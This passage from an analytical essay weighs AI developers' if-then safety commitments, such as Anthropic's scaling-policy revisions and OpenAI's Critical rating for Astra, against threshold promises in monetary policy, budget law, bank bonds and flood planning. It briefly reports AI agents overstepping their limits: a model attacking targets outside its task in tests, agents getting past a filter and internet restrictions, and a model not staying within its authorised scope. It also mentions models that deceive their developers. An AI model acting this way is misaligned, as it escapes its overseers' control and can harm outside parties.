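He also acknowledged the effect on Anthropic's own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have greatly damaged the company for little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. This is close to what the example predicts, since disputing the trigger harms a company much less than obeying it.

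Events in November 2026 give some support to his remedy, which was to make an honest finding less burdensome. Under the 2025 policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required security against state-backed thieves, which would probably have meant a long pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic could declare that its threshold for automated research had been met and keep working. But the public gains less from a candid announcement if the company has to do so little in response.

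Anthropic already knew in 2023 that careless rivals might race ahead, since METR's original proposal and Anthropic's first escape clause both dealt with that danger. The ambiguity of the tests and the politics do seem to have surprised the company. It had hoped that by the time it reached the higher thresholds, the world would see the dangers clearly and governments would help with safeguards that no company could provide alone. Karnofsky points out that the first policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak.

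The old commitment therefore depended on a political forecast. It set no date for the dangerous capability, but it relied on governments being ready to act whenever that capability arrived. If the same capabilities had arrived ten years later, the politics might have been different. Timing still mattered, because the promise was practical to keep only under certain political conditions, and nobody knew when those would hold.

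### What had Anthropic promised?

People still disagree about whether Anthropic promised to pause alone. Karnofsky calls the old commitments "implied" and accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave. Several critics in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reply that the promise was explicit. They cite Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had quoted the first policy to rebuke someone for doubting the promise. In that passage, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to comply with its safety rules.

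Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, and by April 2026 the market's estimate was roughly zero, according to thezvi. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines could never move.

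The documents support part of each account. Anthropic's policy was plain about pausing, but it also contained an escape clause, and the board could amend any of it after consulting the Trust. Because Anthropic could change the policy, GovAI regarded all the old commitments as conditional in principle, though it accepted that the company had let people think otherwise.

A promise like this can still bind a company if it is hard to change, but outsiders had no way of knowing how hard that would be. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, told critics that staff were discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025. Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month. So for about a year, outsiders relied on a published promise that some employees were already trying to replace. Early discussion doesn't mean Anthropic had decided on the change, and thezvi reports that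 the board approved the final version only very recently. But anyone who used the public text to predict Anthropic's conduct in 2025 had much worse information than its staff.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, argued that the stronger impression had helped Anthropic recruit people worried about safety, dismiss its critics, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the early statements were much more ironclad than they should have been and called this poor judgement. He rejected the point about regulation because companies had meant to test these rules before they became law, and the test had exposed a flaw. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Anthropic benefited from the promise before it had to act on it, like a government that cancels a patent after getting the invention.

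Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to obey the old policy for its own sake. Habryka called it obviously unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but still thought people should hold a company to account for breaking its word. The blogger thezvi argues that the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise is that people get angry and trust the company less. If they excuse every well-argued reversal, the next promise will be worthless because the company will have no incentive to keep it.

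Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting, but he feared that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm, an effect he compared to boiling a frog. Karnofsky could answer that the old thresholds weren't setting off an alarm either, because the tests were so ambiguous. Painter's point still matters for people who disagree about timelines, because without a threshold at which they've agreed to stop and argue, each of them has to decide from a series of reports when the risk has become too high.

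### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI faced a clearer case in the summer of 2026. Its 2025 framework required it to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first warned on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, was on hold until 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began the release two days later.

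OpenAI restricted what people could do with the model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Much of the protection comes from these restrictions. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, the model carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

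In one sense the commitment held. OpenAI gave its flagship model an embarrassing label, stopped some work and added protections, which is more than the simple theory would predict. But OpenAI also wrote the Critical standard and decided when Astra had reached the threshold and when its safeguards were good enough. Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. The safeguards may have been ready because OpenAI had prepared for months, or OpenAI may have settled for what it could finish by September. The framework contained no fixed standard that an outsider could use to check the safeguards.

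The response also delayed only some training, and only by a few weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might require a pause of several years. Astra therefore shows that a company may honour a trigger when doing so means a short delay, but not what OpenAI would have done if adequate safeguards had needed another year.

### What made companies stop in 2026

Both companies halted work several times that year, but mostly because something had gone wrong.

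| Period | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI's internal Astra work that fell short of new controls | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber ability |
| August | OpenAI's deployment-focused reinforcement learning, for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | Breaches of real organisations by its models during evaluations |
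| Late September | OpenAI's other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent that got around internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

Only the first of these clearly followed from a capability threshold that a company had set in advance. News reports attribute the late September pause to the conduct of AI agents, but they differ on which incident prompted it. The Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that slipped past a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

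Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, so the company acted before any public harm. But those tests concerned whether the model obeyed limits, a question that OpenAI's main framework leaves mostly to research, and they were apparently not part of any if-then commitment.

The frameworks may still have helped, because they gave companies testers, monitoring teams and managers who were used to the idea that safety staff could delay a launch. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have shelved a flagship model in 2022, when it had no such framework. Incidents also make a pause easier to defend, because a company can point to what its agents did instead of arguing about what a novice might do with a model's advice.

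These pauses complicate Karnofsky's case. He had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He may well be right, since most of the pauses lasted weeks and most had other causes. But they show that a leading company can stop some of its work without immediately losing its place. After its August pauses, OpenAI released Astra and claimed the lead in several fields.

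A company that waits for an incident does not need to forecast capability, but it has to hope that the first incident will be small enough to learn from. It also needs to decide when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume after the September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge.

Since October, triggers have fired without causing a general halt. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with a Critical rating. Anthropic's declaration in November made any model over that threshold "highly capable" under its policy. That classification requires outside review if Anthropic removes important information from a Risk Report on such a model. It requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Such evidence is hard to imagine because OpenAI announced in September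 that it had built an automated research intern.

Mathur reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model until January and assigned 100 staff to safety work. These are real sacrifices, and the company's chief executive has argued publicly for a slower pace. But the policy doesn't appear to have required the delay.

### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

Some safety advocates have proposed *retroactive* if-then commitments, which ask what a careful person would have written in 2020, before any model came close to being dangerous. One likely answer is that developers should pause if an AI system shows signs of deception or pretends to share its developer's aims. Models have since done this in experiments, or come close enough that people dispute whether they have. The advocates conclude that companies should act as if they had signed the commitment in 2020, and pause until researchers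 agree on a response. They argue that people have grown used to each warning sign as it appeared, and then decided that only something more alarming would justify a pause.

The argument's weakness is that it relies on hindsight. Anyone writing such a list today knows which signs have appeared and can choose those. A real list from that period would have included some signs that turned out to mean little. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A company that could never revise such a threshold would have to keep acting on fears formed when people knew less.

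Anthropic's published revisions offer better evidence, because the company wrote the original thresholds in advance. In 2023 it said that early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help were grounds for ASL-3 protections. A year later it decided that the capability levels it had chosen did not justify those protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below.

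The clearest case came in February 2026. On the tenth, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the entry-level researcher threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of research. GovAI pointed out that this also removed the duty to make an affirmative case that the company had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same questions, and it now publishes Risk Reports.

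Anthropic also loosened its policy after smaller lapses. In its first year under the policy, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in one field its tests were not designed to establish the promised sixfold margin. The next version doubled the testing interval and dropped the margin. The company judged that neither lapse had created much risk, and its reasons for both changes were sensible. But if a company relaxes each rule after missing it, its compliance record will look better than it would have under the original rules.

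Not every revision loosened the policy. Anthropic added a threshold for automated research in 2024 and a category for sabotage by AI systems in 2026. It also clarified what counts as a dramatic acceleration, and a smaller acceleration may now qualify. The 2025 policy estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so doubling the pace meant roughly a thousandfold yearly gain. That estimate included a threefold yearly gain from improvements after training. Excluding those improvements, the required gain would be about 138-fold, compared with 81-fold in Anthropic's current illustration. The comparison is rough because the new figure is only an example and the new test also measures progress against the fastest earlier pace.

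Anthropic tended to add new dangers to its policy while they were still distant and to loosen requirements as they came close, as time inconsistency would predict. But a company also learns most about a threshold when its models get near it, so one that revised its policy in good faith might leave a similar record. Outsiders could better tell these explanations apart if companies kept testing new models against their old thresholds and published the results. Readers could then see that a model had crossed the 2023 threshold and why the company no longer thought it mattered.

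A threshold that keeps moving is worse than an ambiguous one for people with different timelines. Someone who expects danger soon accepted a conditional promise instead of immediate action. If the company raises the threshold as fast as its models improve, the condition will never be met, even if that person's forecast was right.

### What binding law would change

In the example, if a law fined the company 50 for continuing, pausing would cost 40 and so be cheaper than breaking the promise. But the law would achieve little if the company could still revise the definition at a cost of 5.

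California's SB 53 works roughly this way. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its published framework. But the company can openly withdraw a promise by changing the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also applies only to what the company puts in the framework the law requires, and Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from that framework.

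The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times the Californian maximum for one violation and enough to influence a decision about a launch. But European rules also let developers set their own thresholds, so the regulator would have to show that a company's reasons for moving a threshold were inadequate.

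A stronger law would take the decision away from the company. It could fix the threshold, or let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed it and whether the safeguards were adequate. Anthropic recommends something similar, with third parties judging developers' arguments for safety and countries harmonising their standards. Karnofsky compares this to American drug approval, where the company has to make the case that its product is safe. A regulator has no product to launch, so it has less reason to dispute an unwelcome test result.

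Such a law would also answer Karnofsky's main objection, because a company that paused would know its domestic competitors had to meet the same standard. Foreign competitors would remain a problem unless their governments adopted similar rules. By its own reasoning, Anthropic should therefore be pressing hard for regulation, but GovAI thought it was doing less than that reasoning implied. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

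Putting the commitments into law would not make the tests any clearer. A regulator with ambiguous results would still have to choose a default, and companies would use the same ambiguous evidence to challenge a costly decision in court. A fixed legal threshold could also be wrong, and it would be harder to correct than a company's policy. Thomas defended the voluntary approach on this ground, arguing that a bad rule does less damage if a company can drop it than if legislators have to repeal it.

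## How have threshold commitments fared in economic policy and finance?

Central banks, legislatures and financial regulators made conditional promises long before AI developers did. For four of these promises, there is a good public record of the forecasts behind the chosen thresholds and of what happened when conditions neared them. All four are famous partly because they went wrong, so we can use them to study how such promises fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

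### The Bank of England and 7 per cent unemployment

By August 2013 the Bank of England had kept its main interest rate at 0.5 per cent for more than four years. A recovery seemed to be starting, and the Bank worried that borrowing costs would climb too early if people expected it to raise the rate soon. Its Monetary Policy Committee therefore announced that it did not intend to raise the rate until unemployment, then 7.8 per cent, had fallen to 7 per cent.

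The committee had considered naming a date instead, but rejected the idea for reasons given in the Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013). Almost any change in the economy would change the right date, and people could not learn from a date how the committee would respond to surprises. If the committee moved the date for good reasons, people might think it had broken its word. A condition seemed to avoid these problems, because the promise would end early if the recovery came early. Karnofsky's 2024 case for if-then commitments rests on a similar hope.

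The committee chose unemployment over economic growth as its indicator partly because statisticians revise growth figures so heavily. Since 1993, the first estimates had shown annual growth rising above 3 per cent on four occasions, and revisions removed two of those within six months. The latest figures showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. Unemployment figures come out every month, rarely change much afterwards, and have a margin of error of only about 0.3 percentage points.

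The committee also had a reason for the level. Bank staff estimated that wages and prices would come under pressure if unemployment fell below about 6.5 per cent, and the committee wanted to start withdrawing its support before then. The threshold therefore had to lie between 6.5 and 7.8 per cent. The gap above 6.5 per cent was a safety margin, and the committee, like the AI developers, chose its exact size by judgement.

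But the 7 per cent unemployment threshold also implied a date. In the Bank of England's *Inflation Report August 2013* (2013), the committee thought unemployment was as likely to reach that level before the third quarter of 2016 as after it. That forecast depended heavily on productivity, which had fallen back to its 2005 level but was expected by the committee to recover along with demand.

How fast unemployment fell depended heavily on productivity growth. Suppose output grows by 2.5 per cent a year and the labour force by 0.5 per cent. If productivity grows by 1.7 per cent, employers need only about 0.8 per cent more workers each year, so unemployment falls by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year and takes almost three years to drop from 7.8 to 7 per cent. If productivity grows by only 0.5 per cent, employers need 2 per cent more workers each year, and the same drop takes about six months.

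The second case is close to what happened. Output grew, productivity hardly improved, and almost half a million more people found work in the six months after the announcement.

| Bank of England report | Latest unemployment rate | When the Bank expected 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 7.8% | Even chance by the third quarter of 2016 |
| November 2013 | 7.6% | More likely than not by the third quarter of 2015 |
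| February 2014 | 7.1% | By the spring of 2014 |
| May 2014 | 6.9% | Already passed |

Outside experts did no better. After the November revision, the economist Costas Milas argued in *The Bank of England's inflation report and what it means* (2013) that unemployment might still take until the second quarter of 2016 to reach 7 per cent. It reached that level about three months after the revision.

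The Bank of England did not raise the rate. The committee replaced the unemployment condition with a broader aim of using up the economy's spare capacity over two to three years (*Inflation Report February 2014*, 2014). Bank staff also lowered their estimate of the unemployment rate at which prices would come under upward pressure, to between 6 and 6.5 per cent, because long-term unemployment had fallen unexpectedly fast. Markit counted some 18 indicators behind the new guidance (*Bank of England sets out expected course for interest rates*, 2014). Analysts told Johnstone that the policy had become confusing (*Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance*, 2014).

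The Bank technically kept its promise, because it had called 7 per cent a "threshold" and not a "trigger", meaning that it would reconsider Bank Rate at that point but might leave it unchanged. (In the vocabulary of AI commitments, 7 per cent was a trigger, but only for a discussion.) But most economists in a Reuters survey expected a rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7 per cent, according to the Bank of England's minutes for November (2013). Bank Rate did not go above 0.5 per cent until August 2018, when unemployment was about 4 per cent.

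The promise was meant to reassure people that rates would stay low, and a household choosing a mortgage needs to know for how long. The committee had recognised that a condition would help only people who had "a view about how those variables are likely to evolve". Households and investors therefore still needed a forecast of when the condition would be met, and the Bank's own forecast was wrong. An unconditional promise to hold the rate for three years would have matched events better, since the Bank left it at 0.5 per cent until August 2016 and then cut it. That was partly luck, because inflation could have forced the Bank to act sooner.

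The committee had prepared for that possibility with three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the promise. One applied if the committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be 2.5 per cent or higher 18 to 24 months later. The committee admitted that this gave only partial protection, because its inflation forecast relied on its estimate of spare capacity. If that estimate was wrong, the committee would get no warning from the forecast. It therefore added outside measures of expected inflation as a second knockout, and let a separate committee responsible for financial stability judge the third. The knockouts were never tested, because inflation fell to its 2 per cent target by December.

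### The Federal Reserve's quieter retreat

The US Federal Reserve had made a similar promise in December 2012, eight months before the Bank of England. It had previously said it expected to keep rates near zero until at least mid-2015. As the financial reporter Beckner noted at the time, it dropped that date and said it expected rates to stay near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, provided that it did not project inflation above 2.5 per cent and that longer-term inflation expectations stayed under control.

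The new condition was roughly equivalent to the old date. The Federal Reserve (2012) described its thresholds as "consistent with its earlier date-based guidance", which implies that it did not expect unemployment to reach 6.5 per cent much before mid-2015. That forecast was also too slow, since unemployment was already down to 6.7 per cent in March 2014 (Pathe, 2014, *Yellen defends Fed's decision to forgo unemployment threshold*).

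That month the Fed removed the number before unemployment crossed it. Every member of the rate-setting committee agreed to remove it, according to minutes in Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*. The committee would instead assess "progress, both realized and expected" towards its employment and inflation goals, which made its own forecasts an explicit part of the condition. The Federal Reserve (2014) said its policy intentions had not changed. One member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the new wording because he thought it created uncertainty and weakened the promise to bring inflation back up to 2 per cent.

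Investors had little reason to be surprised. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Fed changes interest rate policy linking to wider data range* (2014), 76 per cent of economists in a survey just before the meeting predicted that the Fed would drop the threshold. Since December 2013 the Fed had also been saying that rates would probably stay near zero well after unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent. By March, investors could therefore infer very little from the threshold about when rates would rise, and they lost little when the Fed dropped it.

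The Federal Reserve had said it would keep interest rates low for a considerable time after it stopped buying bonds. When a reporter asked its chair, Janet Yellen, how long that meant, she suggested around six months. That timeline upset investors, and share prices fell while short-term bond yields rose. The Fed eventually raised rates in December 2015, with unemployment at about 5 per cent.

The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) reported that the British switch also caused little reaction in financial markets. Britain's difficulties had come earlier, because within weeks of the announcement unemployment began falling much faster than forecast. By November 2013 investors expected a higher path for interest rates than they had in August, although the promise was meant to keep such expectations from rising too soon. The Fed's threshold lasted 15 months, which gave the Fed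 time to prepare people for the change.

Anthropic likewise removed its entry-level researcher threshold just as its models were becoming hard to distinguish from such a researcher. But Anthropic's change removed a duty, whereas the Fed had already told the public what it would do beyond 6.5 per cent and kept doing it after removing the number.

### Automatic cuts and hopeful projections

In 1985 the American government was running a deficit of more than $200 billion, and official projections had it approaching $300 billion. Congress responded with the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set deficit limits that fell each year, reaching zero in 1991. As the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* explains, if Congress did not meet the limit through ordinary legislation, an executive order called a sequester would cancel enough spending to meet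 it.

The bill's automatic spending cuts were meant to be so crude and painful that Congress and the president would agree on something better. Richard Kogan, a congressional staff member who worked on the bill, says in KERA News' *The Last Time Congress Built A Doomsday Machine* (2013) that everyone involved insisted the cuts would never happen. A pause clause can work in a similar way if the prospect of stopping persuades a company to finish its safeguards in time.

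The law's trigger was weak because it depended on a projection. Nobody knows a year's deficit until the year is over, so the law used an estimate made near its start. If the estimate was low enough, the government made no cuts, and it faced no penalty if the deficit later turned out to be higher. Suppose the limit is $100 billion and an honest projection is $130 billion, so the government has to cut $30 billion. If each extra percentage point of assumed economic growth lowers the projected deficit by $15 billion, officials can avoid every cut by assuming two points more growth.

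Congress had tried to keep the projection neutral by giving the final say to the head of its audit agency. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck this down because Congress could remove him, so he could not exercise executive power. The following year, Congress gave the job to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. An administration that disliked the cuts could now influence the forecast that would trigger them.

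Congress also raised the limits in 1987 and moved the balanced budget to 1993.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit after the 1987 revision | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | – | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | – | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
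| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

The deficit exceeded the limit in force every year, yet the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester* counts only one significant round of automatic cuts before 2013, in 1986. Optimism was one reason for the gap, but a recession and the rescue of failing savings banks also added a great deal to the deficits of 1990 and 1991, and few forecasters foresaw the full cost.

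In 1990 Congress faced automatic cuts far larger than it was willing to accept, so it changed the system to cap annual spending and require that new tax cuts and benefits be offset elsewhere in the budget. These rules applied to decisions that Congress controlled, whereas a recession could raise the deficit without a vote.

The Act may still have done some good. While it was in force, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis judged that the limits had held spending down, but predicted that the government would work harder to escape them. Defenders such as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wanted to keep the automatic cuts. A threat can influence people who expect to escape it, if escaping takes some effort. But the limits were easiest to escape in the years when they should have mattered most, as one would expect from time inconsistency.

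### The bonds that Switzerland wrote off early

After the 2008 financial crisis, banks began to issue bonds designed to absorb losses in an emergency. Investors in these "additional tier 1" (AT1) bonds earn higher interest but can lose everything if the bank gets into serious trouble. The bonds issued by Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had two triggers. One was a numerical threshold for the ratio of the bank's core capital to its risk-weighted assets. The other, called a "viability event", depended on the regulator's judgement that the bank could not survive without help.

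The numerical trigger relied on a forecast that losses would deplete a bank's capital before it collapsed. Credit Suisse instead failed because customers lost confidence and withdrew their money. Its capital ratio was about 14 per cent at the end of 2022, at least twice the level at which the bonds' terms required a write-off. On 15 March 2023 the Swiss authorities declared that the bank still met its capital and liquidity requirements. By the end of that month it had drawn 168 billion francs in emergency loans, according to finanzen.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* (2026).

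On 19 March the government arranged for a rival bank, UBS, to take over Credit Suisse. It also added a clause to an emergency ordinance that day to let the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, order a write-off. FINMA wrote off all the AT1 bonds, worth about 16.5 billion francs. Shareholders, who normally lose money before bondholders, received some compensation. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* quotes an email that Credit Suisse sent FINMA that afternoon, strongly urging it not to declare a viability event.

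Bondholders sued, and in October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court announced that the write-off "lacked legal basis" (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The lawyer Maria Oberlin-Chiriaeva summarises the court's reasons in *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court Has Annulled FINMA's Decision On Credit Suisse* (2025). Credit Suisse had enough capital, so neither of the events described in the bonds' terms had occurred, and the new clause in the ordinance was unconstitutional. The court did not treat emergency loans as evidence of a capital shortfall. FINMA had approved terms narrower than the law, and those terms counted against it.

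FINMA (2025) said it would appeal the ruling, arguing that the write-off had been part of a rescue that needed extraordinary state support. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling while it considers the case, so the bonds are still worthless. An American appeals court rejected a separate claim in July 2026, but only because Switzerland has immunity as a state. In October 2026, Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* reported that the Swiss appeal was still pending.

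### Where an AI commitment resembles these cases

Unemployment and capital ratios were good guides in ordinary times but became misleading in the unusual conditions the commitments were meant for. This happened even though Britain's unemployment figures were accurate and the Swiss court accepted that Credit Suisse had enough capital. AI developers have the same problem with proxies such as biology question sets, and their measurements are much worse.

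The British case is the clearest example of a condition that implied a date, but the consequences of getting the date wrong were mild. The Bank's promise restricted it only until unemployment reached 7 per cent, so when that happened earlier than expected, the Bank was released from the promise. An AI commitment, by contrast, starts to restrict the developer when its threshold is reached. If that happens two years early, the safeguards may not exist. The Bank could also correct a mistake at its next monthly meeting, whereas a developer can't recover stolen model weights.

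Gramm-Rudman-Hollings is a closer match, because its trigger imposed something painful on the people who could influence whether it was set off. Some AI commitments also depend on the developer's own forecasts. Anthropic used a forecast to set off its trigger for automated research in November 2026, when doing so required few immediate sacrifices. The experience with Gramm-Rudman-Hollings suggests that a company would forecast less candidly if the result were a long pause. The temptation may be stronger for an AI company than it was for Congress, which had no competitors to worry about. A developer could fairly easily copy the Bank's partial remedy, a second condition based on outsiders' expectations.

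In the Swiss case, FINMA used its discretion to act while the numerical trigger was still far away, which complicates the usual worry that people will use discretion to avoid acting. Waiting for the ratio to fall might have meant waiting until the bank had collapsed. Acting outside the written terms has led to more than three years of litigation, but a regulator with clearer legal powers might have avoided much of that. FINMA also had no money in the bonds, whereas a developer deciding whether its own model has crossed a threshold has far more to lose from saying yes. That puts the developer closer to the position of Congress and the White House than to FINMA's.

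## How have triggers fared for floods, droughts and epidemics?

Flood planners have a better trigger than the Swiss regulator had, because a tide gauge measures the sea level that causes flooding, whereas a bank's capital ratio is only a rough guide to whether its customers will panic. They have also thought hard about how to tie decisions to conditions instead of dates, because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise.

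### Adaptive pathways

Planners have traditionally chosen the most likely future and designed the best scheme for it, which can fail badly if they guess wrong. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out an alternative. For each measure, planners identify an "adaptation tipping point", the conditions under which it is no longer adequate, such as the sea level at which a wall is too low. They draw the measures as lines on something like a metro map. Each line ends at its tipping point, where planners have to switch to another measure.

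The date of a tipping point need only be roughly right. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of a point that planners expect within 50 years on average, but that might come after 40 or 60. However, most measures take time to build, so planners have to decide at least that long before the tipping point. If a new wall takes 20 years, they should decide in year 30 on the average estimate and in year 20 on the earliest. They monitor "signposts", such as sea level or water use, to find out which estimate is closer.

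Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that existing management would be good enough for about 30 years. With newer models, the estimate was about 50 years, if the aim was to limit shortages to one year in ten. Planners could correct the date and keep the map. But the researchers had calculated the first date by assuming that the climate and the economy would change at a steady pace, which is a rate forecast.

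The method also lets people with different outlooks agree on a first step. In the Dutch example, people who trusted government control wanted to manage the lake's level, while those who put the environment first wanted farmers to change their crops or land use. Both groups, and a third that preferred market solutions, could accept starting with more efficient water use. They could put off the larger argument until their routes diverged.

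Trends are much easier to see in some signposts than in others. Sea level and land use change gradually, but floods and droughts vary so much from year to year that planners may need decades of data.

### London's tidal defences

London has used this approach on a large scale. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, opened in 1982. According to GIZ (2024), the German government's development agency, engineers designed it to last 60 years using climate assumptions from the early 1970s, and a major change to the defences would take 20 to 30 years. Planners began work on a long-term strategy in 2003. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) gives each measure a lead time and a decision point, and calls for a review if conditions differ significantly from the plan's assumptions. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the finished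 Thames Estuary 2100 Plan in 2012.

The barrier closes against storm tides, while walls upstream hold back ordinary high tides. As the sea rises, more tides would overtop those walls, so the barrier has to close more often and engineers have less time to maintain it. The agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average, and plans to raise the walls before closures reach it so the barrier can stay open for higher tides.

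The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a ten-year monitoring review, covers ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls and the number of people at risk. The agency may move its deadlines at each review, but it does not propose to change the heights to which it will raise the defences. It calculates the deadlines from the required height, the present water level and a forecast of how fast the water will rise.

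The sea level at which planners have to decide is:

decision level = highest tolerable sea level − (rate of rise × lead time)

Between 1990 and 2018, sea level at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year relative to the land. At that rate, with a 30-year lead time, planners should decide when the sea is 11 centimetres below the limit. In the highest official scenario, the sea rises by 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, an average of about 10.5 millimetres a year, and this margin grows to 31 centimetres. As with AI triggers, planners can calculate the margin without knowing when the limit will be reached, but they still need to know the rate. An error in the rate matters less for sea level than for AI. If the sea rises twice as fast as expected, the margin has to double, whereas an AI developer has to square its margin if capability grows twice as fast.

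Even with more than a century of measurements, the rate of sea level rise depends on the period chosen. It was 1.4 millimetres a year from 1911 to 2018. An earlier review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found a rate of about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014. This was slightly above the plan's projection, but the review concluded that a much faster rise was unlikely.

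The agency updated the plan in April 2023, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains.

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new arrangement working | 2070 | 2070 |

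In 2021 the agency found that the sea had risen at about the rate the plan originally projected. It still expected to bring the upstream deadline forward, because it had adopted a higher projection of future sea level and a higher estimate of today's spring tides. It chose the highest official scenario because a flood in London would do so much damage. The agency moved the decision on the barrier to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work, up from five. So monitoring can correct a plan before the danger grows, but here the corrections came mostly from revised forecasts and longer lead times.

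The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*. Unnamed officials said that frequent closures had worn out the gates and hindered repairs, and that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. Five years earlier, the Environment Agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures, but closures varied so much from year to year that a trend would have been hard to detect. The barrier had closed five times or fewer in most years, but 50 times in the stormy year from mid-2013.

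If the barrier has to be replaced by 2050 and the work takes 20 to 30 years, it should start between 2020 and 2030, so a decision in 2040 would be at least ten years too late. If the deadline is 2060, a decision in 2040 would be just in time if the work takes no more than 20 years. The planners measured sea level well and chose a cautious forecast of its rise, but the barrier's working life may depend more on wear than on sea level.

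### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the American West. Its reservoirs fell from about 94 per cent of capacity in October 1999 to 54 per cent in September 2007, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2007). The Bureau, which runs the main dams, had no specific rules for operating the two largest reservoirs in a drought. In December 2007, after negotiations among seven states, the federal government adopted guidelines that tied cuts in water deliveries to the level of Lake Mead, one of the two reservoirs.

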